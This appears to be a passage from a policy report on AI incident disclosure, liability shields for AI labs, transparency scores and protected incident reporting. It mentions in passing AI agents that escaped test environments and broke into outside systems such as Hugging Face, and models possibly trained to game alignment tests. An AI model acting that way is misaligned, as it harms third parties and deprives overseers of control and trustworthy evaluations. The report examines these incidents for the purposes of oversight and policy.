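Anthropic's October report is the disclosure most likely to have been voluntary. But it followed months of criticism of OpenAI for staying quiet, and came ten days after the leading labs had promised the White House stronger controls and audits. Anthropic was also about to file to sell shares, and investors can sue a company that hides a serious problem. Admitting to such an incident in October probably did Anthropic less harm than it would have in June, because its main rivals had already done so.

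These cases do not show whether legal protection would have brought the facts out sooner. OpenAI said the delay in Australia was because it wanted to finish investigating, but a company that feared a lawsuit might give the same reason. A short first notice, like the "marker" in antitrust cases, would have addressed OpenAI's stated reason by letting it report before it finished investigating.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

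On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

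Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A lab needs to protect some information, and METR's agreement with OpenAI over Hugging Face let the company decide what became public. But even if OpenAI fired the three for an unrelated breach, colleagues who believe that talking to an approved outside evaluator could get them fired will probably say less.

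SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. It does not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. A law that relies on evaluators to learn what labs know would need either to protect employees who talk to evaluators or to give evaluators direct access to the labs' records.

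### Incidents nobody revealed

Each of these cases is known because someone noticed it and disclosed it. Outsiders could study the wiki and RubyGems incidents because the agents left thousands of posts and hundreds of packages in public. Outsiders have no such evidence when an agent misbehaves entirely inside a lab's own network. METR, which had access the public lacks, documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder.

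For the same reason, readers cannot use the table to rank the labs. OpenAI appears most often, possibly because its agents misbehaved more, outsiders examined it more closely, or it searched its old records more thoroughly. Until September, Google was one of the few leading labs that had not disclosed a breach of this kind, though its incidents had happened four months earlier.

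## Surveys of what AI labs publish about safety methods

AI labs publish much more about how to test and train models safely than about their own incidents, and they get no legal protection for it. A government that wanted to offer labs something in exchange for disclosing their methods would first need to know what they already publish.

### Research papers

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading US universities. The researchers classified 1,178 as work on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

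Google DeepMind publishes the most papers. The researchers counted 969 of its papers on generative AI of all kinds, compared with 369 from Microsoft, 64 each from Meta and OpenAI, and 62 from Anthropic. These counts split credit for papers with authors at several institutions. The researchers probably undercounted Meta's papers, because they did not collect papers from its website. OpenAI and Anthropic have a large influence for the number of papers they publish. On safety and reliability, they and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

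The companies' safety research mostly concerns models before release, especially testing and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Only 67 company papers dealt with high-stakes uses or risks of AI products. Nine of these were about medicine, eight about misinformation and six about behavior such as flattery or persuasion. None of the papers on behavior, from companies or universities, covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. OpenAI's finding about long conversations belongs to this neglected area, but OpenAI published it five months after the sample ended.

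Strauss and colleagues think companies keep data on their products private because they fear lawsuits and competitors. That cannot fully explain the gap in research, since high-stakes topics made up only 6% of the universities' papers too, though the universities mostly lack the data. They propose giving outsiders access to companies' logs, with protection from liability, and compare this to US banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions to the government and protects them from civil suits over reports they make in good faith.

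A count of papers leaves out research that a lab decided not to publish. Anthropic's 62 papers could be most of its publishable research or a tenth of it. The FDA had the results of all the antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues studied, so they could measure how many were unpublished, but nobody outside an AI lab has a list of its unpublished studies. The counts also don't show why publication seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The company may have been keeping papers from competitors, or its researchers may have been busy building its Gemini models.

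### Transparency scores

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking every company the same questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose a model's size and training data. The average score was 41, down 17 points from 2024. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

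Some of the fall came from stricter criteria, but companies also disclosed less. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google was late with the report and model card for Gemini 2.5. A model card, or system card, is a document that a lab issues with a model to describe the model and its testing. Only 30% of the companies the Stanford team contacted agreed to prepare a report on themselves, down from 74% in 2024.

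Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), perhaps because business customers ask for documentation. The large labs in the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. The index suggests that these labs want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, published rankings may push the lowest-ranked companies to disclose more but have little effect on the large labs.

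The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more directly about safety. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on their safety practices. The table compares the results with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale where an F is 0 and an A+ is 4.3.

| Company | Overall score, July 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Grade for information sharing, July 2026 |
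|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | B− |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | D− |

Most scores rose a little over the year, while xAI's fell by almost half. Since the institute's winter 2025 edition, scores have fallen for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek and risen for Meta. Small changes mean little, because the institute added companies and indicators between editions. The grade for information sharing covers whether a company publishes the rules its models should follow, but also which pledges it has signed and how it lobbies. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the public learned that labs were involved in that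 summer's break-ins.

### What system cards leave out

Even a long system card can omit the information outsiders need to check its claims. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviewed the cards of models that anyone can download. Their safety sections often include a warning that the model may produce harmful content, but don't explain how the developer tested the model, what failures the developer saw or when the safeguards weaken.

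*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reviewed the cards of 14 image and video generators for information on child safety. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Midjourney, Grok Imagine and some other popular systems had no public card. The paper cautions that a company may have safeguards it has not documented.

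Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers publish scores on capability tests, but few publish scores on tests of safety, fairness and similar qualities. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. A government that wanted better model cards could specify what they must contain, such as the test procedure and the failure rate, and have someone check them.

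### Commitments to report incidents

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what labs had promised to do after a serious incident. It found no public framework for reporting such incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than the company's standard protections. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with authorities if a model posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with. Both promises concern dangerous abilities, so they would not cover most of the incidents of 2026. The labs may have had internal procedures that the institute could not see.

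Labs do regularly report one kind of incident, the misuse of their models by outsiders. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, describe Anthropic's report of September 2026, which covered a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Such reports help governments and other labs spot similar schemes. Publishing them also harms a lab's reputation less than admitting a failure of its own, since outsiders take the blame and the lab can show that it caught them. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

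People outside a lab also find flaws, but many companies are poorly prepared to hear about them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 companies whose products rely heavily on AI. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws and only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI. About 40% offered to pay for valid reports. Companies that build models did better than the rest, with only 8% lacking a channel.

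Policies that mention AI flaws are more likely to accept reports of those that resemble ordinary security problems. All nine that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it. Reports of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) were accepted by only 3 of the 11 policies that mentioned them (27%), reports of harmful or insecure output by 10 of 22 (45%), and reports of false statements by the model by 1 of 7 (14%). Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. That reasoning makes sense for a security team, but the Raine family's lawsuit is about harm to a user in his own conversations. Some companies, including Google, take such reports through a separate channel.

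*FLARE-AI* found that recipients of reports of AI flaws do not pass them on to other organizations by default, so someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to tell each company. The paper presents a free tool that can send one report to several companies and databases.

### Why labs give some methods away

Publishing a test's questions can spoil the test or help attackers, so labs have reason to keep them private, as they also do when registering a test in advance. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is already hard to tell whether labs' training has simply taught models to game alignment tests.

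A lab can still publish the procedure and the results. For the failure that OpenAI reported, other labs mainly needed to know how long the conversations were, how OpenAI scored the answers and how often the safeguards failed. Publishing those details would not have spoiled the test or helped an attacker much.

Publishing a method can also benefit the lab. Unlike an incident report, which draws attention to a failure, a good test shows competence and helps recruit researchers who want to publish. Strauss and colleagues credit alignment research with helping to make OpenAI and Anthropic prominent. If other labs adopt a test, its inventor has helped decide what counts as safe. Disclosure can therefore give a lab a competitive advantage, in which case it needs no other reward. However, a lab has the most reason to promote tests on which its own models do well.

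In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results. That October, Anthropic released Petri, free software that uses one AI model to test another in simulated conversations. Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability was useful to defenders and also advertised how capable the model was.

Rewarding every published method would therefore be wasteful. A government would do better to reward labs for disclosing what they leave out, such as tests that their own models fail or the details others need to repeat a result.

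### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Labs can also share findings with one another without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes an exchange among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, based on the agreement of March 2025. They share three kinds of information:

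- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks

The companies may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or fix a known gap in a model's training. The forum also set up legal and technical safeguards to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

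This avoids some of the problems with publication, because attackers do not see the details and the public cannot hold them against the company. But none of the three categories is a technique for making models safer, so a lab can warn its rivals of a problem and keep the solution to itself. The forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members but gives no figures or examples. Outsiders cannot tell how much the companies share or whether one contributes much less than the others. After the Hugging Face breach, executives elsewhere in the industry publicly pressed OpenAI for details. This suggests the exchange had not given everyone what they needed, though some of the executives may have worked for companies outside it.

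The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses are generally better suited to voluntary sharing than to mandatory reporting. It warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a duty to report to a regulator. The argument is partly self-interested, since the Forum's members would benefit from narrow reporting duties, but the concern is reasonable. Reports to Denmark's aviation regulator halved between 1996 and 1998, after it had to start releasing their contents, and rose sharply after a 2001 law protected the people who filed them.

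### Antitrust law and the proposed exemptions

Competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that this risk discourages labs from working together on safety, even though courts would probably allow most such work. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some arrangements as legally safe. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. The labs may equally have wanted to protect their trade secrets.

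The antitrust risk depends on what the labs agree to do. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, which should favor an exchange of test methods. A joint promise to pause development is riskier, because a court could treat it as an illegal agreement to restrict output. The six companies in the forum's exchange have found a way to share some information under current law, so antitrust law is probably a smaller obstacle to sharing findings than to acting on them together.

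Felstead proposes several remedies. The agencies could issue new guidelines that cover safety research, or the Justice Department could review particular plans in advance. Congress could extend a law that already limits antitrust damages for joint research, or create an exemption like the one for cyber threats in the 2015 Act.

Representative Bob Latta of Ohio drafted an exemption of this kind in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would let two or more "non-Federal entities" exchange information in good faith about serious AI security risks. The amendment takes that term from the 2015 Act, where it includes private companies, so AI developers would qualify. They could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove its good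 faith, and price-fixing would remain illegal.

The amendment would remove one risk of sharing but would not require labs to share anything, and the 2015 Act, which offers similar terms, has brought few contributions to the government's system. The amendment would not protect a lab from claims by people its product had injured. The risks it lists include help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system. It could therefore cover a warning about agents that escape their test environment, but probably not a warning that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations with people in distress.

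## The text of AI bills that trade liability for published safety reports

Some legislators have gone further than Representative Latta and proposed protecting labs from lawsuits by people their products injure, if the labs publish safety documents or accept outside inspection. The *RISE Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, covers errors in professional work such as medicine and law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, usually called SB 3444, covers catastrophes. California's SB 813 originally covered almost any injury or property damage if a licensed private body had certified the AI product. Congress has not passed the RISE Act, SB 3444 stalled in committee, and California enacted SB 813 in September 2026 only after legislators removed the protection.

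| | RISE Act | SB 3444 | SB 813 as of March 2025 | SB 813 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab discloses | How it built, tested and instructed the model, and known failures | A safety protocol and a summary of test results | Risks, incidents and fixes | Nothing |
| Who receives it | The public and professional users | The public | A private certifying body | Nobody |
| What the lab gets | Immunity for errors in professional use, unless it was reckless | Immunity for catastrophes, unless it was reckless | A defense against injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Courts may consider an audit as evidence |
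| Who checks | Nobody before a lawsuit | Usually nobody before a lawsuit | The certifying body | An auditor, if the lab hires one |

### Immunity for errors in professional work

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act on June 12, 2025. Under the bill, if a doctor asked an AI product about a drug and it gave a dangerous dose, the patient could still sue the doctor, but the developer would be immune unless it had been reckless or committed willful misconduct. Her office explained in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals would keep their duty to check an AI system's output and stand behind their advice. The developer's disclosures are meant to help them do that.

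Before release, the developer would have to publish a model card covering the model's training data, test methods, results and safeguards. It would also have to publish the model's specification, which includes the hidden instructions the model receives before a user's question and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. Professionals would get a separate account of the product's known limitations and failures.

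The bill also requires developers to disclose failures they discover later. Suppose OpenAI sold a version of ChatGPT to therapists and then found that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. OpenAI would have 30 days to add this to its published documents, even if nobody had been hurt. If it missed the deadline and the omission then led to a client's injury, it would lose its immunity for that injury.

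This penalty has gaps. A developer that hides a failure keeps its immunity unless the injured person can show that the missing update caused the harm. The 30 days start when the developer discovers the failure, so a developer that avoids looking has nothing to publish. Polinsky and Shavell described this problem. No agency reviews the documents. People can sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation, but an incomplete model card is harder to challenge. The card only has to meet industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so a vague card may be enough if every lab publishes vague cards.

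The RISE Act would not have affected the Raine family's lawsuit, because Adam Raine used ChatGPT himself and not through a professional. As of April 2026, AIP's tracking page for the bill, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), showed no cosponsors and no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

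### A shield for catastrophes

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. The bill would protect developers from liability for "critical harm" caused or materially enabled by models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million in computing costs to train. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

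Oddly, the threshold means that if a lab's carelessness helped a terrorist poison 99 people, all of them could sue the lab, but if the terrorist poisoned 100, the shield could stop every suit.

To qualify, a lab must publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of matters such as how the lab tests for and addresses catastrophic risks. At release, the lab must also publish a summary of its test results and how it addressed any risks it found, so bad results should appear in some form. But the bill does not require the lab to publish incidents, near misses or failures that it discovers after release. A lab that promised to monitor its model and then stopped might even keep its liability protection, since the condition covers only what the lab did before release.

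A lab would not need new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by accepting certain European Union requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Only the federal option requires access for outside testers, and it would let the government release information about models already on the market.

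The bill's only explicit rule against false statements covers the certificate a lab files to show it has such a federal agreement, and the bill sets no penalty for breaking that rule. An injured person could argue that a false summary of test results fails to meet the conditions for the liability shield, but a court would have to decide. That argument would be harder to win if the report were only incomplete, because the bill requires only summaries and lets labs redact them.

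Illinois's SB 3444 would also have produced little new information. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and SB 3444 treats a developer as complying if it follows another state's "substantially similar" rules. A lab might therefore have gained immunity in Illinois by following California law. Morten makes the same complaint about drug patent extensions.

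OpenAI supported SB 3444. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes this support as a shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills, and reports that critics found the measure unusually permissive. The bill missed its committee deadlines and went back to the Assignments committee on May 22 without a recorded vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. No further action had been taken as of June 2026.

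Illinois chose to require disclosure instead of trading legal protection for it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on July 6, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Labs will need outside audits from 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so it gives injured people no new right to sue.

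### Certification by private bodies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorize several private bodies to set safety standards and certify the labs that meet them. Joining would be voluntary. A certified lab would be protected from tort claims over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

Ball thinks a certified lab "could and likely should" still face liability if its model escaped its test environment and began defrauding people. By that reasoning, certification would not have protected OpenAI from claims over its agents' break-ins in 2026, since no customer had told the agents to attack anyone.

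SB 813, by California State Senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered much more legal protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes the version of March 26, 2025, which would have let the state attorney general license bodies to certify AI products. If a product was certified when it injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a complete defense unless its misconduct was intentional. The defense would also have covered careless deployers and users. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, and Ball was a fellow there.

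In return, each certifying body would have needed a plan for getting developers to disclose detected risks, incidents and efforts to reduce risk. The public would have seen mostly aggregated information. This design came closest to covering the incidents that labs keep to themselves, and it gave someone the job of checking them. But a developer that lied to its certifier would have kept the defense until it lost its certificate, unless a court found intentional misconduct.

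The committee's analysis also gave reasons to doubt that the certifiers would be strict. They would compete for customers, which would give them a reason to lower their standards, and they would audit their own independence. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's license but not change its plan.

In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0. The presumption was still in the bill that May, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

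The legal protection proposed in SB 813 did not survive in the law that California's governor signed on September 9, 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a system for designating expert AI auditors by 2028, but labs don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an auditor's application of a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This gives labs little they didn't have before, because courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California had pointed out in 2025. The auditors must report each year on their own methods and independence, but not on what they find at labs.

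### Immunity for the inspectors

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would also use licensed private bodies, but it would require developers to disclose and fine them if they don't, rather than offer relief from liability for disclosing. Developers of advanced models would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so some of the 2026 break-ins might have qualified. Developers would also have to publish a safety report with each new model and could not knowingly include false information in it. Fines would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

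The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records and would report its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

The bill does give these verifiers immunity from most lawsuits. If a model that a verifier had assessed caused a catastrophe, injured people could sue the verifier only if they could prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Firms might not take the job without this protection, since one missed danger could bankrupt a small firm. But a verifier that was merely careless would risk only the loss of its license. Developers could still be sued for ordinary negligence, because the bill preserves state laws that do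 not single out AI developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### How much a shield is worth

A liability shield is worth only as much as the liability it removes, so a lab's response to the same bill depends on how much it expects courts to award. Suppose publishing its safety findings would cost a lab $30 million in lost advantage, and it expects injured people to bring claims for $500 million. If the lab thinks courts will award 4% of that amount, a full shield saves it $20 million and it declines the offer. If it expects courts to award 20%, the shield saves it $100 million and it accepts.

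A liability shield benefits labs by roughly the amount that injured people give up. If the threat of lawsuits does little to make labs careful, removing it reduces safety only slightly but gives labs little reason to disclose their findings. If the threat makes labs much more careful, they will want the shield, but the public gives up more safety to get the findings.

A liability shield combined with a compensation fund could save labs money without leaving victims worse off, because much of the money paid out through tort litigation goes to legal costs. Ball cites estimates that victims receive only about half of it, compared with 85% in the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines. Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 includes a fund.

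In late 2026, it was unclear how much liability a shield would remove. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that courts had few precedents on whether the developer or the customer pays when an AI agent causes harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks wanted to rely on existing liability law instead of new rules, but legal experts doubted that this law was strong enough. A lab that expects to win most lawsuits has little reason to trade disclosure for protection now, though one that fears a single enormous judgment might disclose a good deal in return for certainty.

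Several bills would make a shield more valuable by making labs easier to sue:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes the draft.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
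- The AI LEAD Act, whose text appears on congress.wiki, would create a federal product liability framework for AI.
- The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) sets out how people could sue AI developers over defective designs and missing warnings.

A draft Senate bill from September 2026 could make legal protection more or less valuable to AI labs. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, which should help people who sue them, but would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If it also overrode claims under state law, labs would face less liability and have less to gain from publishing safety reports in exchange for protection.

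A legislature that wants AI developers to disclose safety findings might do better to strengthen liability first and then reduce it for those that disclose, much as environmental and antitrust regulators do.

### Trade secrets

SB 3444 lets a lab make "appropriate redactions" to its published safety reports to protect security, trade secrets and "proprietary information", and the lab does not have to explain them. If OpenAI had measured how often ChatGPT's safeguards failed after 300 messages, it could have called the figure proprietary and left it out of the report.

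The RISE Act is stricter. A developer may redact its model specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must give a written reason for each redaction. The bill allows no redactions in the model card. But the developer decides what counts as unrelated to safety, and nobody reviews that decision unless someone sues.

The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact trade secrets and details of how they prevent risks, but requires them to justify the redactions and send the government an unredacted copy. A regulator could then notice that a failure rate was missing, even if the public could not.

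Laws that force companies to publish trade secrets may also face constitutional claims. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The case concerned safety data that pesticide makers had given to the EPA. The Court held that disclosing data submitted under a 1972 law that promised confidentiality could be a taking. But it found no taking for data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because companies then knew that the EPA could publish their data and submitted it anyway in order to sell pesticides.

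In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish. The lead opinion distinguished the pesticide case partly because Massachusetts gave the companies nothing in return except permission to keep selling a legal product.

Companies can argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content.

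A voluntary bargain is less vulnerable to both claims. A lab has no constitutional right to immunity from negligence suits, so a state that offers immunity in return for publication is offering a valuable benefit that the lab can refuse. Pesticide makers were in a similar position after 1978. A court might still object if the law made liability so ruinous that no lab could realistically refuse the offer.

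Legislators could offer liability protection to get more detail than they could safely demand. They might require every lab to publish a redacted report, then protect only the labs that also publish the failure rates and test methods they would otherwise withhold as trade secrets. SB 3444 instead offers protection in exchange for a redacted report.

### Immunity or strict liability

Supporters of these shields think lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI. Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers are generally not liable when customers misuse them. Because intelligence is useful for almost anything, almost any misuse of it could count as foreseeable. Judges and juries without expertise would set the first safety standards through whichever cases reached them. Victims would also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. A group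 of academics and civil society experts supported SB 813 because they thought private certifiers could update their standards faster than a government agency.

The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks because an AI lab has more control over misuse than a phone company does. A phone company does not train its network to refuse dangerous requests or monitor calls for them, while Ball's own list of safeguards for AI labs includes monitoring for illicit requests. The threat of liability can therefore do more to reduce misuse of AI than misuse of telephones.

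The California committee mainly objected that immunity reduces companies' incentive to take care. Under the original SB 813, a company could have put a certified self-driving system on the road despite noticing serious safety problems, and the family of a pedestrian it killed could not have sued. If a certified chatbot had encouraged a user's suicide, the user's family could not have sued either. The committee added that companies would have a reason not to examine a certified product's dangers, because what they learned might prove intentional misconduct.

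The liability shield weakens the incentive to prevent harm most when the harm would be catastrophic. Suppose a lab can spend $20 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. The precaution prevents $40 million in expected harm, so a lab that would have to pay for the disaster should take it. Under SB 3444, the lab saves nothing in damages unless a court would find it reckless, which usually means it knew of a serious risk and ignored it. A lab that measured the 0.5% risk and did nothing might lose the shield, so it would be safer in court if it had never measured the risk.

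Supporters can reply that liability might not make labs much more careful, because labs have other reasons to avoid a disaster and a large enough one would bankrupt the lab before it had paid most of the victims. But protection from damages that a lab could never pay is also worth little to the lab, so it is a weak reward for disclosure.

Some critics would expand labs' liability instead. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that labs should be strictly liable for harm from advanced AI, however careful they had been. Weil would also let courts add punitive damages when a smaller incident showed that a lab had risked a catastrophe it could not pay for. If an AI agent caused $5 million in damage but its release had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, a court might add up to $100 million for that risk.

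Ball objects that strict liability would be especially hard on developers who let anyone download their models, since users can remove the safeguards. Ball expects any liability regime to amount to strict liability for these developers, because they could always have kept the model closed and controlled it more tightly.

Strict liability could make some findings easier to disclose. Injured people would not have to prove that a lab had been careless, so the lab would risk less by admitting what it knew. The punitive damages Weil proposes would partly reverse this, because a lab's own estimate of the danger could be used to increase them. A legislature could respond by reducing punitive damages for labs that had reported the danger before anyone was hurt, while still making them compensate people in full.

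## Proposals for protected incident reports from AI labs

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes how, two weeks earlier, its on-call staff advised letting a hacking test continue after an alert. Other labs can use this account to write better instructions for their own on-call staff, but if Hugging Face sued, its lawyers could also use it to argue that OpenAI continued despite a warning. The details that help engineers most, such as what the staff saw and the reasons for their decision, are often the ones that help prove negligence.

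The RISE Act and SB 3444 would shield labs that publish documents about their models. Other proposals cover the reports labs write after something has gone wrong. A lab would usually send its report to a government body, which would offer some protection to encourage a frank account.

### How a candid report reaches a jury

In US courts, plaintiffs can use a company's own statements against it. A rule of evidence generally bars them from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, but many courts apply this rule only to the repair and not to the investigation behind it. If a lab replaces a faulty monitor after an incident, it can usually prevent plaintiffs from using the replacement to prove negligence, but the jury may still see the memo explaining why the old monitor failed.

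Running an investigation through lawyers gives limited protection, mainly to documents that a company prepares for a lawsuit. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing, because the bank would have wanted much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. A lab that shares a report widely enough for its engineers to learn from it similarly risks having to hand it over in a lawsuit.

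If attorney-client privilege protects a report, voluntarily giving it to the government can end that protection. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, held that the owner of privileged documents could no longer withhold them from private opponents after voluntarily giving them to prosecutors, even though the prosecutors had promised confidentiality.

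Companies have also asked courts to protect honest self-criticism in general, mostly without success. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the same appeals court refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews. It reasoned that companies have strong reasons to do such reviews anyway, above all to avoid lawsuits over unsafe conditions. AI labs have those reasons too, so they will probably keep investigating their failures, though they may write less down.

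### Four protections and their gaps

Suppose a lab's AI agent breaks into a hospital's billing system, and the lab tells a federal agency that lab staff had dismissed an alert. The agency or Congress could protect the lab in several ways.

| Protection | What the lab avoids | What the lab still risks |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | Penalties from the agency that made the promise | Lawsuits by the hospital, state governments and other agencies |
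| No use in court | The report as evidence | A case built on logs and testimony, and bad publicity |
| Confidentiality | Publicity, and rivals reading the report | Penalties from the agency, and a court order to hand over the lab's own copy |
| Reduced penalties | Part of a fine | The rest of the fine, damages and bad publicity |

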